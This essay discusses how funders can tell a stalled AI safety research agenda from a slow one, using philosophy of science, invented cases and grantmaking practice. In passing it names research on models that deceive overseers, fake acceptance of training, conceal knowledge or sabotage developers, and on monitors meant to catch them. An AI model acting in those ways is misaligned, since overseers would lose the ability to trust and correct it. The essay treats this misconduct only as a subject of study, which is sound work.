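# When to move funding away from stalled AI safety research

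## What makes an AI safety research agenda stalled rather than slow?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Some of this work deals with products already in use. Much of it concerns future systems more capable than any that exist, which might run unattended for weeks, produce results that no person can check line by line, or mislead the people responsible for them. Interpretability researchers try to read what happens inside a trained model. Oversight researchers look for ways for people, often with help from weaker AI systems, to judge the output of stronger ones. Other groups test models for dangerous abilities or look for mathematical guarantees about behaviour.

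A research agenda is a sustained line of work with a shared goal and a shared idea of how to reach it. Understanding language models is a goal, and it becomes an agenda when researchers plan to do it by splitting the models' internal activity into parts that each stand for one concept. People can join that plan, divide up the work and agree on what would count as a result. Foundations, public agencies and private donors pay for many agendas, and AI companies run others with their own staff. Sooner or later, each of them has to decide whether to move money, people and computing power away from an agenda that has gone a long time without results. Google DeepMind faced that decision over sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting up a model's activity in this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, faced it over an agenda it began in 2017.

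In most applied research, people can measure progress by testing the product. A battery chemist, for example, can build a cell and measure how much charge it holds. A safety researcher whose method is meant for a future system can't test it on that system, so they use proxy tasks, which can be measured on current systems and are chosen because success on them should indicate progress towards the real goal. The link between the proxy and the goal is a guess. A method that works on today's models may fail on later ones, and a method that looks useless today may need a more capable model to work. The absence of disaster is also weak evidence that a method works, since nobody has yet built the systems it is for.

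### Four conditions that look alike from outside

A funder who sees several years without a notable result could be looking at quite different situations. Some invented cases show the range.

Suppose a group of mathematicians wants to prove that a system able to rewrite its own code will keep its original aims. At the outset, they said the proof would take about fifteen years and listed the four intermediate theorems it would need, in order. In year five, they have proved the first theorem and part of the second. Nobody can use any of this work yet, but the group is roughly on schedule. The agenda is slow, as its backers always expected, and it may be sound. The evidence that it is slow rather than stalled is a plan dated before the money arrived and an outside mathematician's opinion that the first theorem bears on the last.

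Another group promised a detector for concealed knowledge, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers that contradict information stored in the model. The first version caught 70 of 100 planted falsehoods. Three years and five models later, it still catches about 70, and it has needed new adjustments to work at all on each new model. This agenda has stalled, meaning it no longer makes the kind of progress its researchers promised, whatever the cause. The funder should look at how the group's own main measure has changed over time and how many of the adjustments came after a failure rather than before a test.

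An agenda can also rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. Suppose a plan for safe deployment assumes that a model trained to answer honestly where people can check will also answer honestly where they can't. Two laboratories train models this way, ask them questions whose answers only the experimenters know, and get false replies half the time. If the result holds up, it refutes the agenda. A careful funder would want to know whether independent teams reproduced the result, whether the failure persists under conditions chosen by the group pursuing the agenda, and above all whether the agenda can do without the failed assumption, since an experiment often refutes one method while researchers can still try another within the same agenda.

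Lastly, a team might be writing test questions about dangerous chemistry by hand, doing good work on schedule, when AI companies begin to generate larger and better question sets automatically for their own purposes and publish them. The team's agenda has then been overtaken, because others will probably produce its results without the funding. All the evidence for this is outside the team, in what other people are producing and whether they will share it.

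These conditions can overlap. A refuted agenda soon stalls unless its researchers change their assumptions, and a slow one may be overtaken after years of work. Stalled agendas are difficult for funders to judge because the label describes an agenda's record but not the cause. The idea may be bad, or it may be good but lack a necessary tool. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when it is reasonable to stay with an idea that keeps failing, and most of the available tests come from that debate.

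### Anomalies and degenerating programmes

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of science, wanted researchers to decide in advance what would change their minds. Imre Lakatos, who worked in Popper's tradition before revising it, summarised Popper's view as the idea that intellectual honesty consists in stating precisely the conditions under which one would give up one's position. This has obvious appeal to funders, because such conditions give them a rule for when to stop funding an agenda.

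Scientists who strictly followed the rule of dropping a theory when observations contradict it would have rejected some of the best science on record. Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden give the standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift against more distant ones over a year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, when telescopes had become good enough. The orbit of Mercury disagreed with Newton's mechanics for decades, and astronomers kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it was eventually replaced.

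In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theory, method and model solutions. Every paradigm has anomalies, which are unexplained findings that conflict with its assumptions. Scientists usually respond to an anomaly by doubting the investigator's skill rather than the paradigm. Kuhn thought this mostly sensible, since a scientist who stopped to examine every discrepancy would finish very little. On his account, an anomaly becomes serious when it persists despite the efforts of the best people in the field, when it bears on the paradigm's fundamental claims, or when it blocks a use that practitioners consider central. For example, errors in Ptolemaic astronomy mattered partly because people needed a reliable calendar.

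The group developing the detector for concealed knowledge can reasonably set aside a failure on one oddly trained model, but if the detector fails on every model that researchers have deliberately trained to conceal things, it can't serve its purpose. Kuhn's ideas are difficult to apply here, though, because he had in mind mature sciences with large communities of practitioners. An AI safety agenda may have only a dozen, most of whom draw their salaries from it, and their sense of what is central can sincerely shift towards whatever still works. A funder therefore needs them to state the central problem in writing from the start.

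Lakatos wanted a test that depended less on the judgement of insiders. He assessed research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of claims its members decline to give up. When a prediction fails, they change the auxiliary hypotheses around the core instead. Lakatos accepted such changes, but he called a programme progressive only if each new version predicts novel facts that its predecessor did not, and some of those predictions turn out to be true. A programme is degenerating if its members adjust the theory after each failure without making any new predictions that are confirmed. Lakatos's example of progress was Edmond Halley, who observed part of a comet's path and used Newton's mechanics to calculate when it would return. The comet came back seventy-two years later where Halley had said it would. Lakatos argued that Marxism was degenerating because Marxists explained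 each failed forecast with a hypothesis they had devised afterwards.

A fact can count as novel even if people already knew it, as long as nobody designed the programme to explain it. Lakatos took this amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar. It is useful in AI safety because a released model may behave oddly before anyone has a theory of why. An agenda deserves credit if its existing theory explains the behaviour, but a theory that researchers devised to fit the behaviour hasn't earned any yet.

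Some safety agendas consist of mathematics and predict no observations. Lakatos had a test for such work too, which he developed using the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap began by asking how evidence can support a scientific theory. Solving that problem raised sub-problems, which raised further problems, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. According to Musgrave and Pigden in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the programme seemed busy and progressive to its proponents because they kept solving problems, even as it drifted further from its original objective. Drift is harmless if the new problem is more important than the old one. In extreme cases, researchers solve only problems they created themselves. A funder can check for drift without following every proof by asking which step of the original plan each year's results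 have made possible.

Differences in funding make it harder to tell a stalled agenda from a slow one. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos granted that gifted researchers with wealthy backers to pay for a few carefully designed experiments might make headway with almost any programme, however fanciful. If so, confirmed predictions partly reflect talent and budget, and a lack of confirmed predictions may too. An agenda with two part-time researchers and no computing budget can look degenerate because nobody paid for the experiments.

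In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means finding it worth working on. The debate over stalled agendas tends to confuse the two. Laudan based acceptance on how well rival traditions solve the important problems overall, and pursuit on how fast they have recently made progress. A young tradition with few results can therefore be worth pursuing long before anyone has grounds to accept it. Funders decide what to pursue, so a grantmaker who doubts an agenda's central claim may still have good reason to fund it, and admired results from ten years ago are a weak reason to keep funding it if little has followed. However, comparing recent rates of progress favors new agendas over older ones that have reached the hard problems, because new agendas get the easy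 results first.

### Feyerabend's question about waiting

None of these tests sets a time limit. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, made this his central complaint in his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Lakatos gives a theory time to develop and judges it only in the long run, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. Feyerabend argued that such standards have practical force only with a time limit. Yet any limit is open to the same objection that Lakatos had raised against hasty refutation: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

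He turned this into a dilemma that affects funders. If grant-giving agencies withdraw money from programmes labelled "degenerating", they will sometimes kill one that would have recovered. If the label has no consequences, Lakatos's method is hard to distinguish from the view that anything goes.

A case from Lakatos's own circle illustrates the first danger. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of massive gains in IQ scores between generations. Heredity could not explain the gains, and the environmental programme, which a funder acting on Urbach's verdict would have cut, moved ahead of its rival.

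Lakatos replied that the philosopher's task is to assess how a programme stands at present, not to tell scientists or grant-giving agencies what to do about it. In his view, people may keep working in a degenerating programme as long as they openly admit which predictions have failed or where new ones have stopped coming. Feyerabend compared this to a state whose police may call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. Musgrave and Pigden, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, find no developed counter-argument in Lakatos's surviving letters and regard the problem as open. The reply is also hard to reconcile with things Lakatos wrote elsewhere. In a passage that appears in *Lakatos, Reason and History*, he described a tradition in which philosophy of science is a watchdog that tries to overrule the defenders of degenerating programmes.

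A funder is in a somewhat better position than Lakatos was, because it can set a date for stopping, which his philosophy cannot supply, by considering what other research the same money would buy. A funder can also end a grant without judging the research worthless, since other people may take it up. And it can easily make admitting failures a condition of the grant by requiring the group to list, every year, what it predicted and what happened.

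### When the obstacle lies outside the research

Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, takes a different approach to the missing time limit, arguing that Lakatos left out a third state, stagnation. Progressive and degenerating programmes can be judged because evidence is coming in that points one way or the other, but a stagnant programme has no incoming evidence to judge it by. Branahl insists that this absence of a verdict is different from a middling verdict. A programme counts as stagnant only if it meets all four of his criteria.

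Branahl calls one way a research programme can stall "pure theorising". The programme's members no longer think it is enough to say that confirmation comes only now and then, and they see the lack of it as a problem. Branahl doesn't set a number of years. He thinks each discipline has a rough sense of how long is too long, and he concedes that Feyerabend would win an argument against any specific figure.

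The programme must also have no serious competitor (the criterion of singularity). If a rival is advancing towards confirmation, that alone makes the stalled programme a degenerating one. Branahl allows exceptions. Several programmes can stagnate at once if the same obstacle stops them all and none undermines the others, as he thinks is true of string theory and loop quantum gravity. A problem may also pass to another stagnant programme, as dark matter might pass from particle physics to the study of gravity.

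The cause of the standstill must also be what Branahl calls a benign epistemic limit, something beyond the researchers' control such as the reach of their instruments, a shortage of money or, more speculatively, the limits of the human mind. Wrong predictions and faulty methods do not qualify. Neither does a field that has finished its work, like classical mechanics, or one working on a pseudo-problem, a question that arises only because the starting assumptions are wrong.

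Finally, the programme must have enough scientific value that abandoning it would be a mistake. Branahl looks for social support, continued funding, a new generation of active researchers and importance to the whole discipline.

His main example is the search for particles beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles. Present colliders reach energies of about 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts, and a planned successor might reach 10⁵ in about forty years. Some of the proposed particles would appear only near 10¹⁵. The right theory may already have been published, but physicists would have no direct way to find out.

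Branahl draws further signs from such cases, which may or may not be present: the programme is already highly developed and addresses ultimate questions, society considers it relevant, funders regularly approve new money, and someone has searched it thoroughly for pseudo-problems. He adds looser signs for sciences outside fundamental physics, to prompt discussion. So many competing papers may appear that nobody can evaluate them, which has the same effect as having no alternatives. The problems may need large teams, which may inhibit innovation. Or a promising programme may get little attention for purely social reasons.

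Branahl's neutral category, "stagnant", can apply to a research agenda whose theory lacks data. It doesn't cover an agenda that has data but no theory to explain it, because researchers can always write another theory and try it on the data they have. Interpretability researchers with access to a model can record its internal activity in almost any quantity. If their agenda has failed for years to explain those recordings, it doesn't count as stagnant. The fault lies with the theory, and the researchers must change or discard it.

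### A worked case: supervising a system that does not exist

Branahl's detailed examples all come from fundamental physics, so the following application goes beyond his claims. Suppose a group of eight people is developing "stepwise sign-off", an invented procedure for supervising a system that surpasses every human expert and every system now available for testing. The strong system must break each plan into small steps, a weaker, well-understood model checks every step, and a person reviews the steps that the checker disputes. The procedure depends on the assumption that any harmful plan contains at least one step that looks harmful by itself. The group promised a first test within three years. After five years, it has proved several theorems about how many checks would be enough but has not run an experiment.

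It is easy to establish that a group's work is still purely theoretical. Suppose the group has also passed its own deadline, and its last two reports name the lack of a test as the main problem. Branahl's wording makes whether the agenda has stalled depend on what the members think. That is a weakness when they are applying for money, so their original timetable is better evidence.

To judge singularity, the funder has to compare the agenda with similar ones. Suppose another team monitors a model's internal activity for signs of harmful plans and has confirmed results on current systems. If that method could do the same job as stepwise sign-off on much stronger systems, stepwise sign-off has fallen behind and no external obstacle excuses it. If the monitoring works only for kinds of harm that people have already labelled, it solves a different problem, and the singularity criterion holds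 for now. The funder should still ask why the agenda has no other competitors, because funders may have turned them away. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that grant agencies favour established work because they judge proposals partly on preliminary results and feasibility, which a proposal to rebuild the foundations can seldom show.

The group cannot control the lack of a strong system, but it can test its assumption about harmful steps without one. A present-day model could write plans with hidden harm in them, and a far weaker model could check the steps. If the funder pays for this experiment, and after two months the checker has missed most of the plans in which the harm comes from a combination of innocent steps, the problem is in the agenda itself. The agenda is still progressing in Lakatos's sense if the group revises the procedure and correctly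 predicts which plans the new version will catch. It is degenerating if the group instead declares such plans out of scope and predicts nothing.

Suppose instead that the checker catches the planted harm at every gap in ability that researchers can arrange today. They still wouldn't know whether this holds at a much wider gap, and that part of the agenda would have to wait. Branahl divides particle physics in a similar way. He accepts that some branches are degenerating, where accelerators have already excluded many versions of a theory, but he reserves the term "stagnation" for research at energies that no experiment can reach. Most AI safety agendas probably need to be divided this way too, since few are wholly untestable on present systems.

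Scientific value seems easy to establish, because the ability to supervise a system that outperforms its supervisors would matter a great deal if such systems arrive. But Branahl's signs of value work poorly for a funder, because he includes continued financial support among them. If a foundation renews a grant because the agenda seems important, and thinks the agenda is important because the grant keeps getting renewed, it is relying only on its own past decisions. His list of external limits has a similar problem because it includes a lack of money, which is an outside obstacle for the researchers but one the funder can remove.

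If the untestable part passes all four criteria, Branahl thinks the diagnosis gives researchers reason to carry on, or at least to pause without disgrace. He is more cautious about large sums. In a note on the planned collider, which he says would cost 20 billion dollars, he suggests that evaluators might "watch and wait" until the field shows signs of movement. For stepwise sign-off, that could mean paying two people, rather than eight, to maintain the theory and prepare the experiment. Physicists must build their own collider, but AI companies are building more capable systems anyway, so the obstacle may disappear at no expense to the funder. However, waiting may leave very little time between the first real test and the day when somebody needs the answer.

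A funder also has more freedom than a scientist in the field, because it can move its money to an agenda with a different goal. Some readers take Lakatos to mean that nobody should leave a research programme until a better one exists, although Musgrave and Pigden doubt that he held this. Either way, a foundation does not have to keep funding an agenda just because no direct competitor exists.

### Tests for the present and tests for the historian

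While the work is going on, a funder can test an agenda by comparing its record with what the group said earlier. A dated plan helps the funder tell whether the work is slow or stalled. Dated predictions show whether the group changes its theory before the results come in or after. The group's original statement of its problem shows whether the work has drifted from it, as Lakatos thought Carnap's had. A funder can also use Laudan's rate of progress to compare agendas of similar age. Following two of Branahl's criteria, a funder can survey the competitors and can often pay for a scaled-down experiment to find out how much of the obstacle is really external. Nearly all of these tests depend on documents that someone had to request before the first payment.

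Other judgements can only be made later. Lakatos held that only hindsight shows whether a degenerating phase was the end of a programme or an interruption, and the thirteen years between Urbach's paper and Flynn's support his view. Branahl admits that pseudo-problems can often be recognised only after someone has found a better way to pose the question, but he thinks it legitimate to act earlier on a well-founded suspicion. Kuhn's anomalies are partly visible at the time. A research manager can see that a failure persists, that it blocks the central use, and that the strongest people are leaving, but not whether the failure will eventually overturn the framework. For a long time, astronomers' failure to detect the expected shift in the stars' positions looked like the same sort of difficulty as the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Better telescopes eventually detected the shift, but the discrepancy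 turned out to come from a flaw in Newton's theory of gravity.

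## Who decides where the money goes, and what do they look at?

Funders who want a dated plan or a list of predictions from a research group should ask before the first payment, while the group still has a reason to agree. In AI safety, funders include foundations, public agencies and AI companies, and each starts and stops work in its own way.

At a foundation, a grantmaker investigates a proposal and recommends a sum. When the grant runs out, they can recommend renewing it at the same size, increasing it, reducing it or ending it. The foundation can also publish a call for proposals to steer researchers towards some topics before they apply. A public agency often commits its money in stages and can cancel a later one, as the British research agency ARIA did in its Safeguarded AI programme. Some agencies also give ordinary grants. In July 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security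 Institute, launched a fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems follow human intent. The fund began with over £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities. The total has since reached £27 million, and the fund has awarded 60 grants.

Research managers in AI companies allocate staff and computing power rather than grants, so a manager can shrink an agenda by moving two engineers to another team or turning down a request for a large training run. A manager may hear about a failed experiment the same afternoon, whereas a grantmaker might read about it in a report a year later. Managers can also reverse a cut more easily while the people who know the method still work at the company. Outsiders often learn little about these decisions. Google DeepMind's researchers publicly explained why they cut back on sparse autoencoders, but a company can also let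 a team shrink without saying so publicly.

### How much money there is

Manifund, an online platform for small grants, compiles a digest of the field's funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) carries a warning that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information, and that some money may appear twice because one funder passes it to another. The edition from the summer of 2026 had these figures for some of the main funders and for Manifund itself:

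| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $400M | $1B | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M | 8 |
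| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | 1 |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is far larger than the others. The $400 million covers only the 226 grants it lists publicly under two of its funds, and the compilers did not know how much it gave in unlisted grants. Its own figures cover slightly different spending. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on the way for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a 2025 total of $157 million for technical safety research alone, which is the most useful of the three totals for someone interested in research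 agendas.

The forecasts for other funders are rougher. For Longview, the compilers doubled the rise in its reported total between December and June. Even a funder's own forecast can be out of date within months. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but within about six months that giving was on track to almost triple. A group that Coefficient Giving turned down in 2024 was competing for a much smaller budget, so that rejection is weak evidence that the same proposal would be rejected now.

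### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy said in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, and more if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas and starred the eight it was most eager to fund. These included tests of whether a monitoring system would catch a model trying to sabotage its developers, and experiments on models that only pretend to accept their training. Ten areas had no mark. The other three had a dagger, which meant proposals would face a high bar, and the foundation advised applicants who had a choice to pick something else.

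The daggered topics were:

- *More transparent architectures*: designing new kinds of language model that people can understand more easily, instead of interpreting the existing kind.
- *Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI*: arguments about how AI will develop and what safety research must achieve, along with foundational work on what an agent is.
- *New moonshots for aligning superintelligence*: entirely new plans for making systems far beyond human ability safe.

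Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the call, explains the daggers. It calls transparent architectures and conceptual work promising in the abstract, but says they have "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to [their] tractability". It says moonshots have failed to make clear progress, especially towards methods that could compete with current language models on computing cost. The foundation added that, for all three, it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from ones that miss the point.

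Only lack of progress is a judgement about the research, and it resembles Laudan's low rate of recent progress. Lack of expertise describes the evaluators, so an excellent proposal on the nature of agency could have failed because nobody at the foundation was able to recognise its quality. Open Philanthropy said that the whole list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and that its priorities would probably change. There is also a risk that a dagger stays in place because of its own effect on applicants. If strong researchers follow the advice and choose another topic, the foundation sees fewer strong proposals in the daggered areas and has less reason to remove the mark.

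Open Philanthropy did not mark a topic with a dagger just because progress was slow. In a footnote to the original version of *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or even decades to yield usable techniques. It still starred one quite mathematical topic, estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling, and particularly wanted theorists to apply. It also left a little room for moonshots by offering planning grants of three or six months, which applicants could use to develop a proposal, look for partners and occasionally run a pilot.

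The unmarked and starred topics gave subtler signals. Open Philanthropy wanted new ways to find the concepts that a model represents internally, especially alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied method. It starred practical uses of interpretability but said that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. An interpretability group reading this in 2025 could have concluded that it would need to show how its results compared with a simple baseline.

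Coefficient Giving gave $46 million for technical safety in 2024. Partly because of its call for proposals, it made over 200 grants in 2025 and more than tripled that total. Its letter doesn't break down the 2025 total by topic, so outsiders can't easily tell how many daggered proposals it funded.

The attitude to ambitious theory has since changed. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that combines theory with experiments. This was its largest AI safety grant and four times what it had planned to spend on the entire 2025 call. At its launch, Resolution described its programme as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". The programme is probably closest to the moonshots topic in the 2025 list. Resolution's researchers came from UK AISI's alignment team and an organisation called Timaeus, and some of their work might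 have fitted topics not marked with a dagger.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* attributes the grant's timing partly to AI systems becoming good enough to make nontrivial progress on theory themselves. If they can, theoretical moonshots became more tractable before anyone had produced the results whose absence had counted against them. Coefficient Giving also had far more money to give, and it now thought that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Such a short timeline would normally count against slow theoretical work, so the case for the grant depends heavily on whether AI can automate that work.

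### How support ends

Foundations seldom announce that they have given up on a research agenda. Most grants have an end date, so a funder can withdraw by not renewing. Open Philanthropy's public grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, shows each grant's recipient, purpose, amount and date, but not decisions against renewal. A reader can't tell from the list whether the funder decided not to renew a grant, or whether the group found another donor or never asked for more.

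A funder can express doubt but keep a group going by making a smaller grant, as Open Philanthropy once did with MIRI. A funder can also build the possibility of paying less into the original agreement. Of Resolution's $160 million, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and the need for computing power. If Resolution can't find enough researchers, the foundation can pay less without first deciding that something has gone wrong. However, Resolution mentions no condition about research results, and the conditions on hiring and computing won't stop funding for a group that recruits well but discovers nothing.

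An exit grant is a final payment that gives a group time to wind down or find other support. Open Philanthropy made a very large one when it left criminal justice reform in 2021, spending $50 million to turn its programme into an independent organisation called Just Impact. It had concluded that it could do more good per dollar in other causes, which doesn't mean the programme had failed.

Newcomers can lose access while existing grantees keep their money. After the 2025 call closed in April, Open Philanthropy left the application form open for three months for people it had asked to revise their proposals. It warned other late applicants to expect a high bar and slow replies, because most of the staff had moved to later stages of the project. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026 because the foundation wanted its staff to spend more time looking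 for gaps in the field themselves. Neither decision implied that the topics had become less promising.

Many refusals are equally uninformative. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a small grants programme made 42 awards from 654 applications. The organisers told the other applicants that many had great ideas the programme couldn't fund for "contingent reasons", such as conflicts of interest, a shortage of money, or the organisers' inability to evaluate a project in enough depth. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep refusing good proposals. It has traditionally tried to spend so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. Under that policy, a group can lose its grant because better opportunities have appeared, even if its own work is as good as before.

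### Should funders keep written scores?

In 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group that had stopped operating for lack of money published a long criticism of how AI safety funders choose what to fund. He had an obvious stake, since five funders had turned his group down: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. But he had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, and he described how those worked. Applicants saw the scoring rubric in advance. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for supplying as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results.

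He found nothing comparable in AI safety. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for its governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them holistically. In its letter to his group, it praised the group's policy ideas, doubted the group's political skills, and said the difference a grant would make did not clear an especially high bar, but it gave no scores. Longview wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard form. The Survival and Flourishing Fund shared anonymous comments from its evaluators, one of whom admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said.

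At the Long-Term Future Fund, an investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund pays if the average is above a threshold, which had risen to 2.9 from between 2.0 and 2.5. This lets the fund rank applications, but an applicant who receives a 2.4 can't find out which weakness led to the rejection. The critic wanted a separate score for each factor, with a written explanation whenever a grantmaker overruled the total. He estimated that a large foundation could pay for such a system with about half a percent of its grant budget.

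Grantmakers gave one critic several reasons for not relying on formal criteria. One worried that groups would chase whatever earned points, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functioning fund had formal criteria, though the critic named several that did, and said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how much each project reduced the probability of catastrophe, but had come to think this was too difficult and used qualitative judgement instead.

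The critic's case is stronger for some grants than for others. A housing charity can count its results within a year, and more apartments are nearly always better. But more theorems might only mean that a group has drifted towards problems it can solve, as Lakatos thought Carnap's programme had. Technical researchers also received more guidance in 2025 than the advocacy group did. Open Philanthropy published eligibility criteria for its research areas, some of them quite exact. For instance, anyone proposing a more transparent architecture had to aim eventually for a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public model. These criteria determined who could apply but did not specify what would later count as failure.

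A record of what the grantmaker expected matters more than a single number when deciding whether to stop funding. Longview says its recommendations to donors include quantitative predictions about key outcomes. If a grantmaker writes down a 60 percent chance that a method will beat a simple baseline within two years, a colleague can check the result even after the original grantmaker has left. This takes little work. Keeping the predictions private gives researchers nothing new to game, but it also prevents applicants from learning from them. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement of a public database for donors, makes the related complaint that experienced grantmakers share what they really think only in private conversations that new funders never hear.

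### Reviewing old grants when grantmakers are scarce

Better records would help with the shortage of staff time, which several funders now consider more serious than the shortage of money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that failing to hire one usually means the money sits in an account for another year. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, expanding existing grants and creating new organisations both take grantmakers' time, and new organisations need far more of it per dollar at the start.

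A rough calculation shows when reviewing an old grant is worth a grantmaker's time. Suppose a grantmaker works 1,600 hours a year and awards $30 million in that time, or $18,750 an hour. A thorough review takes 40 hours, which delays $750,000 of new grants. If the old grant costs $400,000 a year, the review isn't worth doing even if it is certain to end the grant. If the old grant costs $10 million a year, the review is worth doing when it has at least a 7.5 percent chance of leading to a cut. A two-hour check delays only $37,500 of new grants, so it is worth doing even for the smaller grant if the chance of a cut is above about 9 percent. A check that short is possible only if somebody wrote down in advance what the group was supposed to achieve.

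These figures are crude. They overstate the cost of reviews by counting delayed grants as lost. They also overstate the benefit by counting a dollar saved from an old grant as equal to a dollar newly granted, even though a funder short of grantmakers can't quickly spend the saved dollar. Where money is plentiful, the main benefit of ending a stalled agenda is that its researchers become available. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so this benefit could be large, but only if the researchers have skills that another agenda needs.

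Small grants will therefore tend to continue or lapse without close review, and grantmakers will rely on signals that are quick to check, such as a group's reputation or another funder's support. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute meant to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Fewer checks at the start are a reason to check more carefully later, but the shortage of grantmakers' time discourages that too. Coefficient Giving has also made some very large renewals, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Long grants save time on renewals but delay the next natural opportunity to stop funding.

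Some people doubt that the shortage has to be this severe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and these critics ask why a larger foundation can't do the same. A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that much of its work is now designing new organisations and recruiting founders, which takes longer than responding to applications. He also gave reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It might be looking for other donors, or be able to use more money but not well enough to meet the funder's standard. It might also have received a grant too recently for a new investigation, or be waiting in the queue.

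Manifund gives budgets to part-time grantmakers with specialist knowledge, whom it calls regrantors. Thirteen of them gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Its best example is Timaeus, which started with $143,000 from regrantors in 2023 and later merged into Resolution. Manifund treats that early funding like an investment in a company and values it at 53 times the original sum. But the increase comes from the $160 million that Coefficient Giving later decided to grant. It shows that the regrantors spotted a group that a bigger funder would come to like, but not whether the research works. If the bigger funder had been influenced by the group's earlier grants, the evidence would also be partly circular.

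### When the money stops for other reasons

Sometimes a whole portfolio loses its funding at once for reasons unrelated to the research. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, became one of the largest funders of AI safety within months of its launch in February 2022. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some groups lost money they had already planned to spend on salaries, and the bankruptcy estate later tried to recover money from some recipients.

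The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is harder to interpret. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave it four years to work out how to control systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, with partial success. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Soon afterwards he joined Anthropic, a rival, to lead work on much the same problems.

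To judge why funding stopped, an observer can look first at what else stopped at the same time. The FTX collapse hit pandemic preparedness and AI governance in the same week as technical AI safety, and no scientific finding could have discredited all of them together. A cut that follows a bankruptcy or a resignation also probably has a different cause from one that follows a failed experiment. The company broke up the Superalignment team less than a year into a four-year plan, and the departure of the team's leaders is the obvious trigger. Leike's account is one side of a dispute, but his next job supports it, since another well-informed employer wanted the same kind of work. However, a company may hire a talented researcher despite doubts about the agenda.

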